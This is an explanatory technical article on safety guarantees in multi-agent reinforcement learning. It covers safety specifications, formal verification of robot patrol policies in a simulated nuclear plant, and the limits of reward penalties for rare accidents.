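# Safety guarantees in multi-agent reinforcement learning with conflicting goals

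## Goals, compromises and safety specifications in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. At every step, each agent picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm shifts the agents' behaviour towards actions that have brought more reward. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) lists applications from poker and Diplomacy to robotics, transport and economic policy design.

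The running example is a warehouse where two robots carry parcels from the shelves to a packing station. They run on batteries and share narrow aisles and one crossing, where they can collide. The operator wants fast deliveries and low energy use, and wants the robots never to hit each other. Most of what follows depends on the difference between the first two wishes, which can be met to varying degrees, and the third, which is either met or violated.

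### The Markov game

The standard model is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It has a set of states $s$. In the warehouse, a state records where both robots are, what they carry and how much charge they have left. At each step, all agents act simultaneously. Each agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$, and together these form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. A transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R_i(s, a, s')$ gives agent $i$'s reward. Both functions depend on the joint action, so whether "drive forward" is harmless for one robot depends on what the other does at the same step.

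A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ is agent $i$'s rule for choosing actions, written as a probability for each action in each state. A joint policy $\pi$ is one policy per agent. When the agents randomise independently of one another, the joint policy is a product policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s).$$

Under a product policy, agents choose their actions independently given the state, which matters for safety. If two robots each enter a crossing with probability one half, both enter with probability one quarter. That probability is zero only if at least one robot never enters from that state. A traffic light would solve the problem, but a product policy can use one only if the designer includes it in the state.

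The return is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Training tries to make the average return large:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes the average over all runs that the joint policy and chance can produce. Agent $i$'s average depends on every agent's policy, so the agent generally has no single best policy.

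Real robots seldom observe the whole state. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the usual model for a team of such robots, the Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process). In this model, each agent acts on the history of its own observations.

### Who learns from what

Independent learners each train only on their own feedback. In the strict version that Yorulmaz and colleagues study, an agent cannot observe the others' policies, losses or random numbers, and it treats the other agents as part of the environment. Independent learning scales well because the agents don't have to communicate. But the other agents are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) points out that this breaks the assumption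 of a stationary environment behind convergence proofs for a single learner.

In a shared-reward team, all agents learn from the same reward, so none gains at another's expense. Such a team can train in several ways. A single controller could choose all the actions, but the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten robots with five moves each have 9,765,625 joint actions at every step.

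The common middle course is centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, describes as the dominant coordination model in current research and applications. During training, the agents may use the global state, each other's actions, or a central critic (a network that estimates how good a joint situation is). After training, each agent acts only on its local observations. Amato knows of no formal definition of the approach, and he includes in it any information or coordination that is present during training but absent during execution. A safety argument has to account for that absence. For example, if robots avoided each other in training because a central component knew both positions, someone has to show that they still do so without it.

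### Conflict and compromise

Goals can conflict within a team or between agents. A team may have several objectives, such as speed, energy use and risk, and improving one may worsen another. Different agents may also have different goals, as when two firms run robots in the same building and each firm cares only about its own parcels. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) covers both kinds of conflict and includes the case where they occur together, with every agent having several objectives and its own priorities among them.

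In one example, two commuters travel to the same destination. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, while a train ticket costs 5 and the trip takes 30. If both take the taxi, they split the fare and pay 10 each.

Treat the pair first as one team that wants low total cost and low total time. Sharing the taxi gives totals of 20 and 20, two train tickets give 10 and 60, and travelling separately gives 25 and 40. The simplest compromise is a weighted sum, which turns the objectives $J_1, \dots, J_m$ into one number:

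$$\max_\pi \; \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k J_k(\pi).$$

With equal weights, the shared taxi is the best option. Once cost carries more than 0.8 of the total weight, the train is best. The result depends on the weights, and somebody has to choose them, often before knowing which compromises are available.

A joint policy is Pareto-optimal if no other joint policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. This definition doesn't require weighting the objectives. Sharing the taxi and taking two trains are both Pareto-optimal, but travelling separately is not, because the shared taxi is cheaper and quicker in total.

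Now suppose that the commuters decide separately, and that each puts a weight of 0.7 on their own cost and 0.3 on their own time. Each then bears a burden of 10 in a shared taxi, 12.5 on the train and 17 alone in a taxi. The matching notion of compromise is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone:

$$J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i',$$

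where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the others. The shared taxi is a Nash equilibrium. So is the pair of train journeys, because a commuter who switches to the taxi alone goes from 12.5 to 17, even though both would be better off if they switched together.

None of these definitions refers to unsafe states. Even if minimizing collisions is added as an objective, the joint policy that causes the most collisions can still be Pareto-optimal because no other joint policy is as fast.

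Rădulescu and colleagues also distinguish between users who judge a policy by its average over many runs and users who judge every single run, a distinction that applies directly to safety. A commuter who must be on time at least 75% of the time over a month is in the first group, and one who cannot be late on any day is in the second.

### Four forms of safety specification

A safety specification states precisely what must not happen, or how rarely it may happen. Four forms are common in the literature, and they differ in strength more than their everyday descriptions suggest.

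The cost limit assigns a safety cost $c(s,a)$ to each step, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and bounds the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

This constraint requires the total safety cost, averaged over all runs, to be at most $d$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular forms. They say it is popular because it has the same mathematical structure as the return, so existing learning methods need little change to handle it.

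The chance limit bounds the probability that anything goes wrong at all within $H$ steps, where $U$ is the set of unsafe states:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\left[\, s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le H \,\right] \le \delta.$$

In words: at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs contain a violation.

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a formal language for requirements on systems with chance in them. A typical safety bound is

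$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge q}\left(\mathsf{G}\, \neg \mathit{unsafe}\right),$$

where $\mathsf{G}$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". In words: with probability at least $q$, a run never enters an unsafe state. For this formula the only difference from a chance limit is that the horizon has no end. The language earns its keep when the requirement is more involved, because designers can nest one probability inside another. The formula $\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.99}(\mathsf{G}\, \mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.95}(\mathsf{X}\, \neg \mathit{collision}))$, with $\mathsf{X}$ for "at the next step", means that with probability at least 0.99 the robots never reach a state from which the risk of an immediate collision exceeds 5%. That expressiveness has a price. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, report that polynomial-time methods can find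 a policy for several plain avoidance bounds at once, given a known finite model. Whether any algorithm can do so for all safety formulas of PCTL is still open.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes single runs and has no probabilities in it. The basic safety formula is

$$\mathsf{G}\, \neg \mathit{unsafe}.$$

This formula means that the system never enters an unsafe state on any run that the joint policy can produce. It covers every run because *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines a joint policy as satisfying a formula only if all the policy's possible executions do. LTL can also express order. The formula $\neg \mathit{enter}\; \mathsf{W}\; \mathit{clear}$, where $\mathsf{W}$ means "weak until", keeps a robot out of the crossing until the crossing is clear, and keeps it out permanently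 if that never happens. These are all safety formulas because a finite stretch of a run is enough to expose any violation.

The same system can meet some forms of safety specification and fail others. Suppose the two warehouse robots have ten possible runs, all equally likely, of which nine contain no collision and the tenth contains three. With a cost of 1 per collision and no discounting, the expected cost is 0.3, so the system meets a cost limit of 0.5. One run in ten contains a violation, so the system fails a chance limit of 5%; it meets a PCTL bound with $q = 0.9$ but fails one with $q = 0.95$. It fails the LTL formula because one possible run contains a collision, and it would still fail if there were ten thousand collision-free runs.

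A policy can meet a limit on expected damage and still exceed that limit in individual runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a toy problem in which an agent can repeatedly go left, gaining one unit of reward and one of damage each time, or go right and stop. If damage is limited to 5 on every run, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average damage is also 5, but that probability implies that about one run in seven ends with more than ten units of damage.

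Conversely, a strict enough cost limit does guarantee a chance limit. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number below 0.01 keeps the probability of a violation below 1%. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes this relation as an equality, which is right only if a run can contain no more than one unsafe step, for example because it ends at the first. Otherwise the cost limit is stricter. If one run in a hundred has fifty unsafe steps and the rest have none, the probability of a violation is 1%, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5.

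Discounting weakens the link between a limit on expected cost and a limit on the probability of a violation. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at the start. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quantifies the effect for a run of $T+1$ steps. If designers score each unsafe step $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe step $-\delta/(T+1)$, and keep the expected total at or below zero, the limit $\delta$ on the violation probability holds exactly without discounting. With discounting, the violation probability can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of order $\delta T (1-\gamma)$. Designers can compensate by tightening the limit, but the policy then becomes more cautious than $\delta$ alone would require.

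### Why training alone does not meet a specification

Standard training looks for the joint policy with the largest expected return. A specification divides joint policies into those that are allowed and those that are not. Adalat and colleagues write the combined problem for a team as

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} J(\pi),$$

where $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ contains only the joint policies that satisfy the specification. Ordinary training solves the same problem with the restriction left out.

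Suppose one joint policy delivers 100 parcels per run and never causes a collision, while another delivers 102 on average but causes a collision in one run out of ten. If the reward is the number of parcels delivered, training favours the second policy. The LTL formula excludes that policy, however many parcels it delivers. The return is still needed to favour policies that deliver parcels, because two robots that never leave their chargers also satisfy the formula.

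Better optimisation does not guarantee safety. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used training algorithms, limits how far a policy can move in one update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "no hard safety guarantee" among PPO's limitations, because that limit applies to changes in action probabilities and does not constrain physical safety. A proof that the best joint policy is safe would not be enough either. Amato notes that finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP takes essentially doubly exponential effort in the worst case, so training usually produces an approximation that the proof does not cover. In the nuclear-plant study in the next section, patrol robots learned a sensible compromise that still had to be checked against a stated requirement.

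### What a guarantee is

A guarantee is a proof that a specification holds for every behaviour covered by stated assumptions. Tests support only weaker claims. For example, 1,000 independent test runs without a collision show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 runs would contain one under the same conditions.

A safety guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove for a single agent that, with high probability, every policy it uses while learning respects a cost limit. They assume Gaussian noise, a prior model whose error has a known bound, and at least one policy that is safe by some margin under every system the prior model allows. They acknowledge that some such knowledge is necessary, because without it nobody can certify any policy as safe. Because the guarantee is a cost limit,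 single runs may still go badly. In their survey of multi-robot control, Garg and colleagues assess whether each family of methods gives a safe policy under suitable assumptions, and whether those assumptions hold in practice. In their assessment, reinforcement learning with explicit constraints meets the first criterion but not the second, and reinforcement learning without them meets neither.

Safety guarantees also differ in when they hold. Vignola and colleagues observe that many methods for enforcing cost limits ensure safety only after learning has converged, and may exceed the limit before then. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give an example with two agents in a row of grid cells, where each agent earns 10 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for a collision. The penalty cannot fully prevent collisions during learning, because the agents have to try actions, including unsafe ones, to learn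 their consequences. Collisions in a simulator do no harm, so a guarantee that covers only deployment may be enough. Robots that learn on the warehouse floor also need a guarantee during training. If that guarantee relies on a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions, it ends when someone removes the shield at deployment.

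## A worked case: two robots patrolling a nuclear plant

In *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) started with a list of requirements for a task much like the warehouse one and trained a system that is restricted in what it may do. In their simulation, two battery-powered robots patrol a nuclear plant with six rooms, numbered 0 to 5. Room 4 is so radioactive that long exposure damages the robots.

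The robots must visit every room at least three times. They must finish without exhausting their batteries, because people would have to enter the plant to recover a stranded robot. They should also spend as little time in room 4 as possible. The risk of damage there depends on the route:

| Way in | Way out | Exposure (seconds) | Risk of damage per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway A | Hallway A | 30 | 0.03 |
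| Hallway A | Hallway D | 34 | 0.04 |
| Hallway D | Hallway A | 34 | 0.04 |
| Hallway D | Hallway D | 46 | 0.07 |

Low exposure and low battery use can conflict. A robot that enters and leaves by hallway A receives the smallest dose, but it may then have a longer drive to its next room.

### From wishes to bounds

To make the requirements checkable, Riley and colleagues wrote them in PCTL:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.80}(\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{finished}), \qquad \mathbb{R}^{\text{battery}}_{\ge 0.35}(\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{finished}), \qquad \mathbb{R}^{\text{risk}}_{\le 0.20}(\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{finished}).$$

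Here $\mathsf{F}$ means "eventually", and $\mathbb{R}$ is the expected value of a running total when the patrol ends. The formulas mean that the robots finish the patrol with probability at least 0.80, they have at least 35% of their battery left on average, and the risks of their visits to room 4 add up to at most 0.20 on average. The formula for finishing bounds a probability, while the other two bound averages, as a cost limit does.

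The cap replaces the goal of keeping exposure as low as possible, and it rules out only one way of making three visits, which is to go in and out by hallway D every time, for a total risk of 0.21. Riley and colleagues also wanted the robots to divide the visits to room 4 so that neither takes too large a dose. The cap doesn't ensure this, because it limits the sum of the two robots' risks, and that sum is the same if one robot makes all three visits.

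### What ordinary training produced

Riley and colleagues first trained the robots as independent learners with Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. Each robot keeps a table with a value $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, which estimates the return that follows. After each step, it moves the relevant entry towards the reward it has just received plus the best value available in the next state:

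$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.3 and the discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.7. The robots chose a random action half the time and the action with the highest value otherwise. They earned a reward for reaching a room, and this reward grew with the time since the room's last visit. They earned an extra reward for moves that used little battery. The reward had no separate term for radiation. Training lasted 200 episodes, each of which ended when the robots had visited every room three times or when something failed.

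The robots needed more than 150 episodes to complete the patrol consistently. Before that, robot 1 often ran out of battery. The joint risk rose sharply in episodes where the robots did not complete the patrol and kept going until a failure stopped them.

The final policy completed the patrol at the lowest possible risk but broke the battery requirement. Riley and colleagues give its risk level as 9, which matches three visits by hallway A at 0.03 each if their scale is in hundredths. The robots failed on the battery even though the reward had a term for it and none for radiation. Nobody could have predicted this from the reward alone, and anyone who checked only the patrol and the radiation would have judged the policy a success.

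In the experiment, one reward with one set of weights led to a policy that broke one of three bounds. Riley (2021) argues in *Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Quantitative Verification* that a simple numerical reward cannot capture safety demands this complex, but this result is too narrow to show that. A larger reward for saving battery might have led to a policy that met all three bounds, though that policy would still have needed checking.

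### Verifying a plan before learning

The remedy has three stages. It extends a single-agent method from *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017).

In the first stage, an expert builds a small model of the problem, called an abstract Markov decision process, that keeps only what the requirements depend on. Here it records which room each robot is in and how many times the robots have visited each room, counted as zero, one, two, or at least three. It leaves out travel times, exact paths and movement within rooms. For battery use, Riley and colleagues took the worst-case distance between two rooms, so the model should overstate consumption. Two robots in six rooms have 36 possible pairs of positions, and six counters with four values each have 4,096 combinations, so the model has at most 147,456 states. A computer can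 search a model of that size exhaustively, which it could not do for the full simulation.

In the second stage, PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, searches the model for policies that satisfy the PCTL formulas while keeping battery use and risk low. If it finds several, the user picks one, for instance by accepting more risk to save battery. If it finds none, the user has to revise the model or relax the requirements. The result is a list of moves such as "robot 2 goes from room 2 to room 0".

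The third stage returns to the full simulation. The robots learn as before, but each may now take only the moves that fit the verified policy. In this case, each robot had two rooms to itself, and they shared the other two. The restriction does not remove every risky move, because one of the robots has to visit room 4.

With the restriction in place, the robots learned to complete the patrol sooner. Their remaining battery was above the required level from very early in training. Their joint risk hardly varied and never exceeded the limit, but it was higher than the risk of the unrestricted robots' final policy. Riley and colleagues accept this because their method aims to satisfy all the requirements and may exclude the policy that is best on any one of them.

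### How far the proof reaches

Riley and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the abstract model and may fail if the model does not capture the problem. For the real system to match the model, no move may use more battery than the assumed worst case, and the risks in the table must be right. Moves must also succeed, because the model does not cover a robot getting stuck in a doorway. In the published fragment of the model, every move succeeds with probability 1. If the rest of the model is the same, a policy that fixes every move finishes the patrol with probability 1 or 0, so the threshold of 0.80 makes no difference.

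The learned policy can also differ from the verified one. PRISM proves the bounds for a policy that fixes each move in order. The robots then learn under a looser restriction that leaves them some choice, and Riley and colleagues do not prove that every policy the robots could learn this way meets the bounds. For example, if a robot may enter room 4 by hallway A, something must also stop it from doing so seven times, because the total risk would then be 0.21. Riley and colleagues write at one point that all policies produced in the third stage will satisfy the constraints, but in the abstract they claim only "a greatly lowered risk of constraint violations", which is closer to what they have shown.

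The model also leaves out collisions. It records only which room each robot is in. In the published fragment, only one robot moves at a time, and both can be in the same room. The warehouse operator's rule that robots never hit each other would need a finer model with many more states.

The experimental evidence is limited too. It covers one small simulated plant with two robots, and the results appear to come from one training run with the restriction and one without. Riley and colleagues do not estimate how much results would vary across repeated runs. The two runs also differ in more than verification, because the restricted robots started with a division of labour that the others had to discover. A third run, with rooms divided by hand and no model checking, would have shown how much of the improvement came from dividing the work.

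Heavy exploration makes the unrestricted robots' results harder to interpret. The patrol takes at least 18 room visits, or nine moves per robot if they share the work equally. A robot that acts at random half the time completes nine moves without a random choice in only about one episode in 500. The training curves therefore reflect partly random behaviour and may overstate how much battery the learned policy would use without exploration. Riley and colleagues do not say whether they switched exploration off before evaluating the final policy. The same exploration makes the restricted robots' results more convincing, because they stayed within the limits even though half their choices were random.

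### Larger teams and other learning algorithms

Riley tested the method on more maps and with other learning algorithms in a doctoral thesis, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (2022), training the robots five times in each main experiment. The first map had eight patrol points, two of them in an irradiated zone, and a risk limit of 10%. Unrestricted Q-learners broke the limit repeatedly, even late in training, although this time they were penalized for radiation damage. With the restriction, the risk stayed at about 7% throughout. The restricted robots had less battery left than the unrestricted ones until about episode 200, after which their reserve improved sharply.

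The 7% is hard to trace back to the proof. The PRISM model that Riley prints for this map adds 0.1 for each entry to or exit from the irradiated zone and 0.2 for each move between the two points inside it. Any complete patrol scores at least 1.2, and the listing does not show how that score relates to a 10% limit. Anyone assessing the system would need that conversion before accepting the guarantee.

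On a map with six patrol points and a risk limit of 20%, Riley compared three learning algorithms under the restriction. The first was independent Q-learning, as before. The second, Team-Q, learns values for joint actions, so each robot takes the other's choice into account. The third, WoLF-PHC, learns a probability for each action instead of always favouring the one with the highest value.

| Algorithm | Combined battery left at the end | Final risk | Last episode in which a battery ran out |
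|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 64% | 15% | 130 |
| Team-Q | 51% | 10% | 60 |
| WoLF-PHC | 68% | 11% | 100 |

All three algorithms stayed below 20% throughout training. The choice of algorithm still affected the compromise between risk and battery, and Team-Q ended with the least of both. There was no unrestricted run on this map, so the results don't show how often the algorithms would have broken the limit without the restriction.

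The largest team had three robots, two of them light and one heavier with better shielding. They patrolled eleven points, three of them irradiated. The policy that PRISM found gave the heavier robot short journeys, almost all to irradiated points, and left the long distances to the light robots. This division followed from the differences in battery use and risk in the model, though nobody had specified it. The risk settled at around 11%, below the limit of 20%.

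Riley also applied the method to neural networks trained with PPO. Three simulated agents had to collect at least six of nine flags in a building with surveillance cameras, while keeping the total risk of detection below 30%. The verified policy allowed them to reach seven flags. In all five runs, the agents learned to collect all seven and kept the risk under the limit. The method can restrict a neural network as well as a table because it limits which moves are available, regardless of how the agent chooses among them.

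A change to the building can invalidate a verified policy. In a simulated search of a damaged building, Riley blocked some passages, opened two new ones, and verified a new policy. Two agents that kept what they had learned about the unaffected rooms collected all six flags reliably from about episode 350, while agents that started again needed about 1,000 episodes. In another version, the agents detect changes themselves and rerun the verification while they learn. This took more than six times as long as reusing earlier learning, and it assumes that the agents recognise every risk they meet. A hazard missing from the model is not counted in the verified total until an agent finds it, so the limit cannot cover the first encounter.

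All the tests were simulated navigation tasks. Riley tested at most three agents and did not establish how many the method could handle, but expects verification to be demanding with more than three. In the six-room plant, a third robot would multiply the number of possible combinations of positions by six, and the model checker has to examine these combinations whether or not the robots reach them during learning.

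The tools could also track only about two objectives at once, so Riley guarantees no more than two for each verified policy. This was enough for the patrol models because completing the patrol is built into the end state, which leaves battery use and risk. Someone with a third requirement, such as a limit on delivery time, would have to check it separately on the policies that PRISM returns, and it's possible that none of them would meet it.

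## Penalties for unsafe behaviour in the team reward

The nuclear-plant robots broke their battery requirement even though their reward had a term for saving battery. An engineer's usual next step is to make such a term larger and train again. For safety, the term is a penalty, a negative reward for unsafe behaviour. If $R$ is the team's task reward and $c$ counts collisions, the robots train on

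$$R_\beta(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - \beta\, c(s,a).$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much each collision reduces the team reward. The engineer picks a value, trains the robots and counts collisions in test runs. If there are too many, the engineer raises $\beta$ and trains again. If the robots are too cautious to deliver anything, the engineer lowers it. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) states that most studies of learned multi-agent systems handle safety constraints through penalties. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) notes that many standard test environments include such a penalty in their reward.

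### What a penalty can achieve

Penalties are popular because they need no model of the environment and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. They only require a way to detect unsafe behaviour when it happens.

A large enough penalty also works in principle. In the earlier choice between 100 parcels without collisions and 102 with a collision in one run out of ten, the second policy now scores $102 - 0.1\beta$, so any $\beta$ above 20 makes the safe policy better. The same reasoning works more generally. Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a joint policy, and suppose that some joint policy $\pi_0$ never causes a collision. The policy $\pi_\beta$ that maximises the penalised return must score at least as well as $\pi_0$, so

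$$C(\pi_\beta) \le \frac{J(\pi_\beta) - J(\pi_0)}{\beta}.$$

The numerator is the task return that the robots gain by accepting collisions. It can't exceed the gap between the best possible task return and $J(\pi_0)$, so a large enough $\beta$ brings the expected cost below any positive limit. However, this bound applies only to the best policy for the penalised reward, which training may not find. The engineer also rarely knows the gap, so they have to find $\beta$ by trial and error.

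### Factory requirements as rewards

*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) turns a full list of requirements into rewards for agents in a simulated factory. Up to eight agents each carry an item through a grid of 5 × 5 machines. Each item needs four randomly chosen processing tasks, and the agents have 50 steps to finish. Most cells can hold only one agent at a time, so the agents have to make way for each other.

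There are three soft rules: use only the type of machine the item needs, stay on the marked paths, and do not collide. The hard rule is to freeze while an emergency signal is on. Ritz and colleagues gave each event a value:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finishing a processing task | +1.0 |
| Each step that passes | −0.1 |
| Operating a machine | −0.2 |
| Leaving the path | −0.1 |
| Colliding with another agent | −0.4 |
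| Ignoring the emergency signal | −1.0 |

The team reward penalises breaking the hard rule, just as it does the soft ones. Ignoring the signal once carries the same penalty as ten steps of delay, and the reward for one finished task offsets it. The hard rule is also the only one that conflicts with the agents' work. An agent gains nothing by breaking a soft rule, because the simulator leaves the agent where it was or leaves its item unprocessed.

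With four agents that learned independently, the penalties for the soft rules clearly reduced violations without slowing the work. With eight agents, the penalties still reduced violations, but the agents needed more steps to finish, both with independent learning and with VDN and QMIX, two algorithms that train agents on a shared team value. QMIX led to more violations than the other two whatever the reward. Ritz and colleagues trained ten sets of networks for each setting, more than in many comparisons. But they present violations as training curves and set no target for them, so the results show that penalties reduce violations, not that the agents meet a stated bound.

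The emergency signal was harder to handle. Six agents that faced every penalty from the start learned to obey it, but they no longer finished within 50 steps. When the larger penalties began only halfway through training, the agents finished in time and kept violations low. Ritz and colleagues suggest that some penalties hamper exploration if they apply too early. The timing then also has to be tuned, and adding penalties gradually doesn't suit every algorithm. With eight agents, it helped the independent learners but disrupted VDN's training.

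Taken literally, the objective that Ritz and colleagues describe for their emergency experiment gives the agents no reason to obey the signal. At each step, the agents receive the change in a running score, and in this experiment the score returns to zero when the episode ends. The researchers also switched off discounting here, so the changes add up to the same total in every episode, whatever the agents do. The agents' good behaviour must then come from some detail of the training, and an engineer could not count on it elsewhere.

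### Compromises that no weight selects

Sometimes no weight makes the operator's preferred policy the best one. Suppose the warehouse robots can handle their crossing in three ways, each scored for task and safety, with higher numbers better. They can rush through (10, 0), take turns at low speed (4, 4), or stay parked (0, 10).

Put a weight $w$ on the task and $1-w$ on safety. Rushing scores $10w$, taking turns scores 4 and parking scores $10(1-w)$. Since $w$ and $1-w$ add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and therefore

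$$\max\{10w,\; 10(1-w)\} \ge 5 > 4.$$

Taking turns is Pareto-optimal among the three policies, but another policy scores higher at every weight. Rădulescu and colleagues call a set of policies a "convex coverage set" if it contains a best policy for every choice of linear weights. Rushing and parking form such a set here, so a search over weights will never find taking turns.

An operator who cares only about averages loses nothing. Rushing in half the runs and parking in the other half gives an average of (5, 5), which beats taking turns on both scores. But half of those runs score zero on safety, so an operator who needs at least 4 on safety in every run has to reject the mix. Taking turns is then the only option that gets any work done.

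A fixed weight does not lead to a particular mix of rushing and parking, even when a mix would meet the safety requirement. At $w = 0.5$, rushing, parking and every mix of the two score exactly 5. At a slightly higher $w$ the robots should always rush, and at a slightly lower one they should always park. If the average safety score must be at least 4, the robots can rush in 60% of runs and get an average task score of 6. But no weight makes 60% better than every other share. An engineer who tunes $w$ would see safety jump between 0 and 10. Methods covered in a later section try to address this by adjusting the weight during training.

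Another option is to combine the scores non-linearly, for instance by taking the lower of the two. Rushing and parking then score 0 and taking turns scores 4. This works only if the rule applies to each run. If it applies to the averages, the even mix scores 5 and wins again. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a forum post by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, lists the point at which to apply such a rule among the open questions. It also describes some relative scale between objectives as unavoidable, and "the lower of the two" does assume that a safety score of 4 is as good as a task score of 4. Non-linear rules are also harder to train with, because the value of the next reward depends on what the robots have already scored in that run. Rădulescu and colleagues note that such rules typically make it intractable to turn the problem into one with a single reward.

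### Rare accidents

The less likely an accident is, the larger the penalty has to be, and very large penalties make learning difficult. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, make this argument for cars that negotiate with other traffic. Suppose a run with an accident has return $-r$, any other run has a return between −1 and 1, and accidents happen with probability $p$. Accidents lower the average return by $pr$. If $pr$ is tiny, a reckless policy can have a higher average return because it overtakes successfully a little more often. To rule that out, $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$. They would like $p$ to be around one in a billion, so the penalty would have to be far more than a billion times the reward for a good manoeuvre.

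The difficulty is the variance, which measures how widely returns scatter around their average. Accidents alone contribute $pr^2$ to the average squared return, and the average return can't be further from zero than $pr + (1-p)$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - \left(\mathbb{E}[R]\right)^2 \;\ge\; pr^2 - \left(pr + 1 - p\right)^2 \;\approx\; pr^2.$$

This lemma is correct, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state its approximation for all $r \ge 1/p$, and it is accurate only when $p$ is also small, meaning that accidents are rare. With $p = 1/2$ and $r = 2$, for example, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Since $pr^2 = (pr)^2/p$, an engineer who makes accidents ten times rarer and raises the penalty to keep $pr$ the same also makes the variance ten times larger.

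For example, suppose an accident happens in one run out of 10,000 and carries a penalty of 100,000. Accidents then lower the average return by 10, which outweighs any ordinary gain, since the returns of two accident-free runs never differ by more than 2. But the penalty also raises the variance to about a million, which is a standard deviation of about 1,000, so estimating the average return with a standard error of 1 takes about a million runs. A batch of 1,000 training runs contains no accident about 90% of the time, and in those batches reckless driving looks like an improvement. When an accident does occur, it produces a huge correction. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, is a common way to reduce such noise, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it won't help much here because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

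They also point out that a learner goes through $1/p$ runs on average before its first accident, and conclude that any algorithm that works on the expected return needs at least that many runs. This is too strong as a general claim, because it assumes that accidents are the only evidence of danger and that they are as rare in training as in ordinary runs. A simulator can start many runs just before a possible collision. A penalty can also apply when robots come too close, as in some of the benchmarks described in *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*. Near misses are more common than accidents, so the penalty for each can be smaller. But someone then has to show that robots that avoid near misses also avoid accidents, including those that give no warning.

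Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that hard constraints belong outside the learning process, so they split the driving policy into a learned part and a trajectory planner that does not learn. The learned part chooses "Desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and for each other vehicle whether to give way, take way or keep a distance. The planner scores paths against these choices and looks for the best one among those that stay on the road and keep away from where it predicts the other vehicles will be. Reinforcement learning can therefore make the car slow or indecisive, but the planner still rejects any path that breaks these constraints.

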